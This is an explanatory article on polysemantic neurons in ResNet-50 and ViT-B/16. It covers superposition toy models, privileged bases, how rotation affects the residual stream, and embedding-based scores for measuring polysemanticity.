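# Polysemantic neurons in vision transformers and convolutional networks, and how attention complicates disentangling them

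## What is a polysemantic neuron, and what counts as a neuron in each kind of network?

A neural network for image recognition passes a picture through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. A *neuron*, or unit, is one coordinate of a layer's output, a single number that rises for some pictures and falls for others. Researchers would like to understand these networks one neuron at a time. Often they can, because many neurons are *monosemantic*, meaning they respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve or a dog's head. A *polysemantic* neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons occur in both main families of vision model, the convolutional neural network (CNN) and the newer vision transformer (ViT). A common claim is that ViTs contain more of them.

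ResNet-50, a CNN that many researchers use as a standard test case, has such a neuron in its second-to-last layer. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) ran photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, through the network and kept the 100 that activated each neuron in that layer most strongly. For one neuron, the pictures sort into lipsticks and boars. Neither label fits both groups, and "lipstick or boar" fits both but doesn't indicate what else might activate the neuron. The same layer has a neuron for printed letters and orcas, and another for badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. It also has a neuron for coral and one for lines. Neurons like these last two seem to be the majority, since a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 neurons stand out as more mixed than the rest.

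A neuron is polysemantic only if the features it responds to are unrelated. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any single neuron matches it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes neurons that mix unrelated features from neurons that respond to one feature in different forms. Its example of the second kind is a dog-head detector that fires whichever way the dog is facing. Left-facing and right-facing heads have different pixels, but both are instances of the feature "dog head".

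Lipsticks and boars have no obvious property in common, but they could share a hidden one. AISafety.info, an introductory website, describes a way to check for this in a neuron that fires on cats and cars. If the neuron really represented sleekness, it should also fire on snakes and ferrets, so one looks for them among the pictures that activate it. But someone has to guess the shared property first. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron that fires on toy windmills and dogs' ears, which seem unrelated but are both triangular. Some neurons that appear polysemantic may have a single meaning for which people have no ready word.

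### A picture's path through a CNN

ResNet-50 takes in a photograph as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, typically 224 pixels on a side. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter is a block of learned weights. At every position the layer multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. In its simplest form, the output of filter $k$ at position $p$ is

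$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c,\delta} W_{k,c,\delta}\, x_c(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $x_c(p+\delta)$ is the value of incoming grid $c$ at a small offset $\delta$ from $p$, $W$ holds the filter's weights and $b_k$ is a constant. The step that removes negative values is the *nonlinearity* (this particular one goes by the name of ReLU). Without it, a stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum.

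The grid of outputs from one filter is a *channel*, or feature map. The network applies the same filter at every position, so a filter that responds to vertical edges detects them anywhere in the picture.

He, Zhang and colleagues built ResNet-50 from blocks of three convolutions, each with a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output (*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, 2015). As the image passes through the blocks, the grids get coarser and the number of channels grows. *Deep Transfer Learning for Breast Cancer Classification* (2024) lists the last two stages as 14 × 14 positions with 1,024 channels and 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels. The network then averages each of the 2,048 channels over its 49 positions, and a final layer turns the averages into a score for each class. The lipstick-and-boar neuron is one of those 2,048 channels.

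### A picture's path through a ViT

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) fed the transformer, an architecture from language processing, patches of images in place of words. The version whose internals researchers study most often is ViT-B/16, where B stands for the "Base" size and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels. A 224 × 224 pixel image yields 14 × 14 = 196 square patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector that also has 768 entries. The match is a coincidence of this model size, since ViT-Large uses vectors of 1,024 entries. The model then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position.

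A *token* is the vector that the network keeps for one patch. The class token is an extra one that starts out the same for every picture, and the network reads its final answer from it. All 197 tokens pass through 12 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part.

Attention gives each token a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, with weights that the network computes separately for each image. Each layer of ViT-B/16 has 12 *attention heads*, which do this in parallel with different weights.

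The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each token separately and applies the same weights to all of them. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity called GELU, which is a smoothed relative of ReLU, and compresses the result back to 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate values is an *MLP neuron*. For token $t$, MLP neuron $j$ has the value

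$$h_j(t) = \mathrm{GELU}\big(b_j + w_j \cdot \mathrm{LN}(z_t)\big)$$

where $z_t$ is the token's current vector, $w_j$ is the neuron's own list of 768 weights and LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector.

Neither attention nor the MLP overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what is already there:

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'))$$

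Interpretability researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. In ViT-B/16, it has 768 coordinates for each token from the first layer to the last, and 24 successive sublayers add to it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that little of this design is specific to images. Every layer of a CNN works locally, whereas in a ViT only the MLP layers do, and attention can use information from the whole image starting in the first layer.

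### Three quantities with one name

Papers on convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs) use "neuron" to mean a CNN channel, an MLP neuron in a ViT, or a single coordinate of the ViT's residual stream.

| Kind of neuron | How many | Values per picture | Nonlinearity acts on it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN channel (last stage of ResNet-50) | 2,048 | 49 | yes, ReLU |
| MLP neuron (ViT-B/16) | 3,072 in each of 12 layers | 197 | yes, GELU |
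| Residual-stream coordinate (ViT-B/16) | 768 | 197 at each layer | no |

An MLP neuron resembles a CNN channel more closely than a residual-stream coordinate does. The MLP neuron uses the same weights at every patch, so its values over the 196 patches form a 14 × 14 map, much as a channel's do, and a nonlinearity acts on it individually. A residual-stream coordinate is one entry in a sum to which every layer contributes, and no step of the computation singles it out as a yes-or-no detector. ResNet-50's shortcuts also keep a running sum, but a ReLU follows each addition.

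To compare how polysemantic ViT and CNN neurons are, we first have to choose which ViT unit to treat as the equivalent of a CNN channel. If the CNN layer has 2,048 channels, we could compare them with the 768 coordinates of the ViT's residual stream or the 3,072 neurons in one of its MLP layers. These choices could lead to opposite conclusions about the same two networks.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, tried to generate pictures that would strongly activate various parts of ViT-B/16. The pictures for MLP neurons showed recognisable textures and objects. Those for the keys, queries and values, which are the intermediate vectors inside attention, showed high-frequency patterns that nobody could interpret. They attribute this to the network packing many concepts into the 768 entries of these vectors, while having room to keep concepts apart in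 each layer's 3,072 MLP neurons. That may be right, but noise in a generated picture can also mean that the generating procedure failed, so the result is weak evidence that individual entries mix concepts. It is much better evidence that the choice of what to count as a neuron matters.

Another, smaller choice is how to reduce each neuron's many values per picture to the single value needed to rank pictures. Dreyer and colleagues take the largest value in the channel. With a ViT, one could take the largest value over the patches, average over them, or use only the class token, and these methods may rank the pictures differently.

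### How researchers read a neuron

The simplest method is to run a large set of images through the network, rank them by a neuron's response and inspect the first few dozen, called the neuron's *top-activating images*. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) write in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* that people usually find polysemantic neurons this way, when they notice that the top images fall into distinct groups. Their example is a neuron that seems to respond to dog noses, metal poles and maybe boats.

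A whole photograph can mislead, though, because it contains more than what activated the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues therefore estimate which pixels contributed to the response and crop the picture to that region. Ghiasi and colleagues instead plot the neuron's value at each patch. The top picture for one of their MLP neurons shows a lizard on a gravel road, and the neuron's values are high on the gravel and low on the lizard.

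*Feature visualisation* is the other usual method, and Ghiasi and colleagues used it to generate their pictures. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the procedure. One starts with random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the neuron's response, changes the picture slightly in that direction and repeats. Without constraints, this produces an image full of meaningless fine-grained patterns, even though the neuron responds strongly to it. Practitioners therefore add constraints, such as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels or a requirement that the picture still produce a strong response after a small shift or rotation.

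Everything in a generated picture is there because it raised the neuron's response, so this method separates causes from things that merely accompany them, which photographs cannot do. But it tends to produce one extreme example, which can hide a second meaning. *Feature Visualization* deals with this by generating several pictures at once and penalising similarity between them. For a neuron that responds to balls, the pictures show different types of ball, which still count as one meaning, but for some other neurons they show several meanings. Top-activating images show variety without this penalty, as long as the second meaning activates the neuron strongly enough to reach the top of the list.

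It is hard to show that a neuron has only one meaning. *Curve Detectors*, a long study of a family of neurons that respond to curved lines, argues that they are not polysemantic, based partly on sorting pictures at many levels of activation, including weak ones. Even so, it concludes only that any second function "would need to be rare".

### From labelled units to the cat-and-car neuron

The first large attempt to label neurons automatically did not record polysemanticity. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where some 1,200 concepts appear, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For each CNN channel, they took the regions where its response was in the top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the marked regions for every concept. The score was the area of overlap divided by the total area covered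 by the two regions. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the score exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold. Bau and colleagues knew that a channel might pass it for several concepts, but they kept only the best match. A lipstick-and-boar neuron would therefore be counted as a detector for one or the other, if it matched anything at all.

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, which would leave little reason to study single neurons. Bau and colleagues found otherwise in the layer they tested, the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early CNN. They applied a random rotation to its 256 channels, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, so single neurons in that layer line up with human concepts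 far more often than random mixtures do.

The best-known exception appeared the same year in *Feature Visualization*, which showed a neuron in InceptionV1, another early CNN, whose generated pictures contained cats, foxes and cars. Black and colleagues consider this, along with a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues, perhaps the first explicit identification of neurons with several unrelated meanings. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues listed the neuron's triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argued that it was not responding to a hidden property these share, because the generated pictures show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. They attributed such neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons.

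### Why mixed neurons matter to an auditor

Suppose an auditor is checking that a model does not rely on make-up when it classifies photographs of people. She sees the lipstick neuron fire and reports a problem. If she has looked at only a handful of the pictures that activate it most, all lipsticks, she will not know that the neuron also fires on boars, and some of what she reports may have nothing to do with make-up. Switching the neuron off to remove the influence of lipstick is riskier still, because it also removes whatever the network used the neuron for in recognising boars, and a test set of human faces will not reveal the damage. Dreyer and colleagues give validating networks in safety-critical settings as one reason for wanting neurons that are easy to interpret, and they suggest that purer units may help with correcting models.

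Polysemantic neurons are a bigger problem when the auditor wants to know how neurons work together. In a CNN, a single weight sets how strongly one neuron drives another at a given offset. If both neurons have one meaning, she can read that weight as a connection between two concepts, such as wheels counting towards cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 connections between concepts, and she cannot consider any of them on its own.

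## Why does a ViT neuron come to encode several unrelated concepts?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on a task. It does not directly favour neurons that people can interpret, and sometimes a neuron that responds to both lipsticks and boars reduces the error more than one that responds to a single concept would. Some of the reasons for this apply to every neural network. Others come from the ViT's design and affect the coordinates of its residual stream much more than its MLP neurons.

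### More features than dimensions

Olah and colleagues attributed the cat-and-car neuron to superposition, in which a network represents each feature by a *direction*, a particular pattern of values across several neurons, and these directions overlap. Superposition is possible because any one picture contains only a few of the features that the network can represent. The overlaps cause errors mainly when several features appear together, which is rare.

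Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training actually produces this arrangement. They used networks small enough to inspect every weight, and made-up data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent, with value 0, with probability $S$, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. $S$ is the *sparsity*. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to reconstruct it:

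$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

The $m$ entries of $h$ are this network's neurons. Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $b$ holds one constant, the *bias*, for each feature. Training minimises

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the *importance* of feature $i$, or how much an error on it costs. For an ImageNet classifier, which has to tell many breeds of dog apart, a floppy-ear detector would have high importance.

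Without the ReLU, the network stores the $m$ most important features at right angles to one another and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. For that linear network, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features. The right-hand sum is the *interference*, which grows whenever two directions overlap, and in a linear network it always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature. The ReLU reduces the error that interference causes. When only feature $i$ is present and $W_i\cdot W_j$ is negative, the output for the absent feature $j$ would be negative, but the ReLU sets it to zero. With a negative bias, the ReLU also removes the output from small positive overlaps.

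Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, one neuron and two features that are each either present (1) or absent (0). The neuron takes the value +1 for one feature and −1 for the other. The output is correct when at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel and the output contains neither. If each feature appears independently in a fraction $p$ of inputs, the expected squared error is $2p^2$. Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected squared error of $p$. Sharing the neuron therefore gives a smaller error whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ the error is 50 times smaller.

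The same calculation can include importance. If errors on the extra feature count $I$ times as much as errors on the other, with $I$ at most 1, sharing the neuron gives a loss of $(1+I)p^2$ and dropping the extra feature gives a loss of $Ip$. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss when $p < I/(1+I)$. If the extra feature is a tenth as important as the other, sharing is better only when each feature appears in fewer than one input in eleven. Elhage and colleagues trained such two-feature networks at many combinations of sparsity and importance, and found sharp boundaries between dropping the extra feature, sharing the neuron and giving the extra feature the neuron to itself.

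### Five features in two neurons

With five features of varying importance and two neurons, the solution again changed with sparsity. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72° apart.

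If each direction has length 1, a feature at angle $\theta$ gives the two neurons the values $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. The last two columns of the table show the outputs for two inputs, with a bias of −0.31.

| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output, feature 1 alone | Output, features 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
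| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Without the bias, feature 1 on its own would produce a false reading of cos 72° = 0.31 for each of its neighbours. The bias removes these false readings but also reduces the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. The network can partly offset this reduction by lengthening the directions.

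Neuron 2 fires at 0.95 for feature 2 and 0.59 for feature 3, so it is polysemantic. If feature 2 were lipsticks and feature 3 boars, this neuron alone could not distinguish a boar at full strength from a lipstick at 62 per cent strength. Neuron 1 would have a value of −0.81 for the boar and 0.19 for the lipstick, so the two neurons together can distinguish them. Rotating the pentagon would not make the neurons monosemantic. No two of its directions are at right angles, so at most one of them can line up with a neuron, and both neurons respond to several features at any orientation.

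In the last column of the table, features 1 and 3 are present. They lie on either side of feature 2, so their sum points in its direction, and the output contains feature 2, which is absent from the input, but neither 1 nor 3. If the features occur independently, two or more of the five appear together in 26 per cent of inputs at 80 per cent sparsity and in 8 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity. The pentagon therefore helps only when features are rare.

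In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) describe a network as dividing limited capacity among features. When five features share two dimensions in a pentagon, each has two-fifths of a dimension. According to Shi and colleagues, in that paper's own toy model the most important features each get a whole dimension, the least important get none, and those in between may share.

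Layers in real networks have far more than two neurons. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A later layer can also use neurons that mix concepts. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that stands for cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another for dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A car neuron in the next layer that fires only when both are active would respond to car wheels but not to the other concepts.

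In all of these toy networks, no nonlinearity acts on the neurons $h$. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with ten features and five neurons that applies a ReLU to each neuron, which makes it more like a CNN channel or an MLP neuron. When each feature was present at least half the time, all five neurons were monosemantic. At 20 to 50 per cent, three neurons were still monosemantic and the other two shared three more features. At 5 to 8 per cent, eight features shared the five neurons and every neuron was polysemantic. The ReLU encouraged features to line up with neurons, but it didn't prevent mixing once features were rare. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this version, which is that the task doesn't require the extra ReLU, so the network tends to learn ways around it.

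These experiments measured superposition in toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition is harder to show in ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 because nobody has a list of those networks' features. Shi and colleagues point out that neuron labels don't give the number of features or the angles between them.

### Mixing when there are enough neurons

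A neuron can be polysemantic even if the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores only two features, "dog" at (1, 0) and "violin" at (0, 1), so each feature has its own neuron. Rotating both features by 45° moves dog to (0.71, 0.71) and violin to (−0.71, 0.71). Both now activate the second neuron at 0.71, so anyone who looked at its top-activating images would call it polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere, and reversing the rotation gives each its own neuron again.

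Polysemanticity therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, while superposition depends on the angles between features, which rotation doesn't change. Rotating the coordinates can give dog and violin separate axes, but it can't do the same for all five features of the pentagon.

Neurons can also look mixed because of the calculation they take part in. A layer could multiply two quantities using the identity

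$$xy = \tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$$

with a few ReLU neurons to approximate each square. Some of those neurons would respond to $x+y$ and fire when either quantity was large. If $x$ measured "dog" and $y$ measured "violin", they would look like dog-and-violin neurons, although $x+y$ is exactly the quantity that the calculation needs. This is a possibility on paper, and it is unclear how many neurons in vision networks work this way.

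A neuron can also come to encode unrelated concepts by chance. Weights are random at the start of training, so one neuron will respond to a given feature slightly more than the others do. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) show with theory and toy experiments that training can amplify this head start. If the same neuron starts ahead for two unrelated features, it can end up representing both, even when other neurons are free. They call this *incidental polysemanticity* and trace it to several conditions, including noise in the neurons and *regularisation*, an extra term in the loss, which in their experiments penalises activity.

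Counting pairs of features gives an estimate of how many such neurons to expect. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and each has a 1 in $m$ chance of starting out on the same neuron. In the toy network, a shared neuron lasts only if it goes up for one feature and down for the other, because the final ReLU then removes the interference. About half the pairs meet this condition, which leaves about $n^2/(4m)$ mixed neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The experiments roughly matched the formula, so extra neurons reduced this kind of mixing without eliminating it.

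It is less clear how well this explains neurons in real vision models. The toy neuron's activation rises for one feature and falls for the other, whereas the cat-and-car neuron's activation rises for both. The toy model was also trained on inputs that contained only one feature at a time. If the two features sometimes appeared together, they would cancel, which would create pressure during training to move them to different neurons.

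Other toy experiments also suggest that the course of training matters. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks that started with negative average biases ended up about as monosemantic as the best networks trained with a penalty on activity, and made smaller errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists training noise, such as dropout, which switches off random neurons, as another possible cause. The noise may lead a network to store features redundantly across several neurons, which can leave those neurons polysemantic. If effects like these are large in practice, a difference in polysemanticity between a ViT and a CNN could come from their training rather than from attention.

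### Why the residual stream has no natural axes

Dog and violin work equally well after a rotation, yet features sometimes line up with neurons. The usual explanation is the nonlinearity. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on which directions the coordinates are. It leaves dog at (1, 0) and violin at (0, 1) unchanged, because neither has a negative entry. After a 45° rotation, violin is at (−0.71, 0.71), and the ReLU turns this into (0, 0.71). Rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5), an equal mixture of violin and dog.

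Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*. They say the neurons in CNNs and in transformer MLPs have one, but a transformer's residual stream doesn't. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it, as the toy network with a ReLU on each neuron showed.

By this definition, ReLU gives ResNet-50's channels a privileged basis, and GELU does the same for a ViT's MLP neurons. *Residual Streams*, a personal blog post, draws a similar contrast between the residual streams of image models and those of transformers, but it places the ReLU before the shortcut is added, while a standard ResNet applies it after.

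Free rotation therefore explains some units better than others. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemanticity to the freedom to change coordinates, and uses ResNet-50's lipstick-and-boar neuron as its example. But that neuron passes through a ReLU, so rotating its layer would change what the network computes. Superposition or chance seems a more likely cause.

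In ViT-B/16, no function acts separately on the 768 coordinates of the residual stream, apart from a minor complication with normalisation. Every attention or MLP layer reads from the stream through a matrix and writes to it through another matrix. Take any rotation $R$ of the 768-dimensional space. Replace every token $z$ by $Rz$, every reading matrix $A$ by $AR^{\top}$, and every writing matrix $B$ by $RB$. Since $R^{\top}R$ is the identity,

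$$(AR^{\top})(Rz) = Az$$

and each layer receives exactly what it received before. If one also rotates the patch vectors, the position vectors and the class token at the start, the new network gives the same answer as the old one for every image. All its MLP neurons have the same values as before. But the 768 stream coordinates have changed completely, and ranking pictures by any one of them would produce a different list.

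LayerNorm, written LN in the ViT formulas, complicates this. It subtracts the mean of a token's 768 values, divides by their spread, then multiplies each value by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. The scales and constants cause no difficulty, because one can fold them into the next matrix. Subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, but it treats the individual coordinates alike. The equivalence is exact for any rotation that leaves this direction in place, and the other 767 dimensions can rotate freely.

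If features point in arbitrary directions, each contributes about $1/\sqrt{768}$ of its strength, or 3.6 per cent, to a typical coordinate of the residual stream. Each coordinate therefore mixes many features, and its top-activating images show whichever ones happen to point closest to it. It would be polysemantic even if the ViT had far fewer than 768 features. This follows mathematically from the architecture if training does not favour particular coordinates. This is also why Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis.

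### Adam and the coordinates of trained transformers

That assumption is only partly true. In large language models, a few residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. A very strong feature pointing in an arbitrary direction would spread over many coordinates, so something must favour individual coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream coordinates. A typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values.

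They rotated the trained model as described above, and its loss of about 3.02 changed much less than it differs between models trained from different random starting points. So the model's function doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. To check whether LayerNorm caused the extreme values, they trained a model with a version of LayerNorm that treats all directions alike. The extreme values were, if anything, more pronounced.

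In another experiment, they placed fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers before training. These models performed as well as ordinary ones, but the extreme values disappeared from the stream. When every layer had its own rotation, the extreme values nearly disappeared inside the layers as well. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah conclude that the effect builds up when all layers work in the same coordinates, and that the model doesn't need it. They mainly suspect Adam, a widely used method for updating weights during training, but don't claim to have proved it.

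Adam scales each parameter's update by that parameter's recent gradients, so its first step moves every parameter by about the same amount. If the gradient for two parameters is (3, 1), plain gradient descent takes a step proportional to (3, 1), and it would take the same step in rotated coordinates. Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45°, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), Adam again steps along (1, 1), and rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which is a different direction. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that over a whole training run, plain gradient descent produces the same model in rotated coordinates, while Adam produces a different one.

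*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that the special coordinates in modern language models generally help to predict frequent words. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their ViTs with Adam, so it is plausible that special coordinates form there too, but these experiments were on language models and don't show it. Even in the language model, the extreme coordinates made up less than 5 per cent of the stream, and they don't make the rest readable.

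### Crowding or the lack of a nonlinearity

Ghiasi and colleagues got readable pictures when they visualized MLP neurons in ViT-B/16, but noise when they visualized its keys, queries and values. They attribute the difference to crowding, where several features share the same dimensions. The noise was worse in deeper layers, and MLP neurons also gave informative pictures in 38 other ViT-family models.

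The rotation argument offers another explanation. Attention compares a query $q$ from one token with a key $k$ from another by taking their dot product within each head. Rotating both by the same $R$ leaves the result unchanged:

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q\cdot k$$

The individual entries of a value vector have no special status either, because the network only averages value vectors across tokens and then multiplies the result by a matrix. A single entry of a query, key or value vector could therefore be uninterpretable even if the vector had enough dimensions to give each concept its own.

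MLP neurons differ from these vectors in being four times as numerous and in passing through GELU, so the comparison can't show which difference matters. Generating pictures for random mixtures of MLP neurons would help. If the mixtures were as readable as single neurons, that would suggest width matters, while noise would suggest that alignment with the nonlinearity does. Bau and colleagues ran a similar test when they rotated AlexNet's channels, and their result favours alignment, but AlexNet is a CNN.

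### Width, position and training data

A broader form of the crowding explanation is that ViTs have more polysemantic neurons because they are narrow. The residual stream of ViT-B/16 has 768 coordinates throughout, while ResNet-50 widens to 2,048 channels. Ghiasi and colleagues found that ViT features progress from textures to parts to whole objects, much as in a CNN. All these features have to pass through the same 768 coordinates, and early features stay there unless a later layer cancels them.

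The effect of this difference in width on polysemanticity is a conjecture, and the toy model gives a reason to doubt it. In an experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons, Elhage and colleagues found that the number of features per neuron depended on sparsity. Doubling the number of neurons doubled the number of features stored. If real networks behave the same way, a wider layer would store more features but mix them just as much, as long as there were far more useful features than dimensions.

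If limited width causes mixing, MLP neurons in ViT-B/16 should be less mixed than channels in ResNet-50, because each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, more than any ResNet-50 layer has channels. The coordinates of the residual stream would be mixed at any width, because the stream has no privileged basis. Training several ViTs that differ only in width would test the effect of width directly.

Position may be another cause. A ViT adds a position vector to each patch's embedding, so every coordinate entering the first layer is the sum of something about the patch's content and something about its location. That this causes mixing later in the network is a conjecture. An MLP neuron can ignore position if its weights are perpendicular to the directions that carry it, and the neuron that picked out gravel around a lizard seems to respond mainly to content.

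Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, report that position remains visible in neurons at deeper layers. They judged this by eye, from pictures built from attention weights without modelling the MLP layers, so their finding doesn't show how much position contributes to a neuron. A neuron that combined "dog" with "top left" would also pose a different problem from one that combined unrelated objects, such as lipsticks and boars.

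Nguyen and colleagues also describe mixed concepts in the first step, where the ViT turns patches into vectors. One filter brings out elephants and fishes, and another dogs and cats. They attribute this to the size of the filters, which cover 16 × 16 pixels, compared with 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 in typical CNNs. But each filter only computes a weighted sum of the colour values in one patch, and an elephant usually fills many patches. The filter more likely responds to a small-scale pattern that occurs on both animals, in which case it has one simple meaning.

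The last possible cause is broad training data. A network that has seen a wider variety of pictures has more features worth storing, and each of them is rarer. The toy model predicts more superposition under those conditions, but it is still a conjecture that this explains ViT neurons. Ghiasi and colleagues examined ViTs trained with CLIP, a method that matches pictures with their captions, and found neurons for abstract themes, including one for morbidity and one for music that responds to a wide range of scenes. They didn't count how many unrelated concepts each neuron encoded, so their findings don't show that broad training increases mixing. The music neuron could look polysemantic to someone who listed only the objects in its pictures, although "music" describes them all.

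Training data is separate from architecture. CNNs can learn from the same captioned pictures as ViTs, and CLIP's developers trained both ResNets and ViTs. Comparing a CLIP-trained ViT with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet would mix the effect of the architecture with the effect of the data.

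## How is polysemanticity measured, and what can each measure miss?

A person can see two groups in the top-activating images of the lipstick-and-boar neuron. But the last stage of ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 channels, so comparing whole layers or networks requires a score that a computer can calculate. To compute most such scores, researchers collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly, use a second network to turn each image into a vector, group the vectors into clusters and measure how far apart the clusters are.

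The second network determines which images count as alike. It is usually CLIP or DINOv2, a ViT trained on unlabelled images. The network turns each image into a vector, called its *embedding*, and images with similar content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions.

### Clarity and polysemanticity

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, define two scores of this kind. For each neuron, they collect the pictures with the strongest responses, usually 30 for ImageNet. They crop each picture to the region that contributed to the response and embed the crop. *Clarity* is the average similarity over all pairs of the $n$ embeddings:

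$$I_{\text{clarity}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the *polysemanticity* score, a clustering algorithm splits the embeddings into two groups, $V^{(1)}$ and $V^{(2)}$. The score compares the sums of the two groups:

$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - \cos\Big(\sum_{v\in V^{(1)}} v,\; \sum_{v\in V^{(2)}} v\Big)$$

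Suppose a neuron's top images are five dogs and five violins. Each embedding has length 1, two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8, and a dog and a violin have a similarity of 0.2. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are of the same kind and 25 are mixed, so clarity is (20 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.2)/45 = 0.47. The sum of the dog embeddings has a squared length of 5 + 20 × 0.8 = 21, and so does the sum of the violin embeddings. The dot product of the two sums is 25 × 0.2 = 5. Their cosine is 5/21 = 0.24, so polysemanticity is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76.

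With the same similarities, other sets of images give these scores:

| Top-activating images | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dogs | 0.80 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| 5 dogs, 5 violins | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| 9 dogs, 1 violin | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 5 dogs, 5 violins, 5 boats | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 10 pictures with nothing in common | 0.20 | 0.44 to 0.63 |

In the first and last rows, every way of splitting the images is equally good, so the score depends on which split the algorithm happens to find.

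The cosine ignores how many images each cluster contains, so 29 dogs and one violin would still get a polysemanticity score of 0.78, as high as an even split. A neuron with three meanings scores lower than one with two, because two of its meanings have to share a cluster. Dreyer and colleagues also used two clusters in *PURE*, and found a neuron whose images were very dissimilar. Splitting them in two hardly made the groups more uniform, apparently because the neuron had three meanings.

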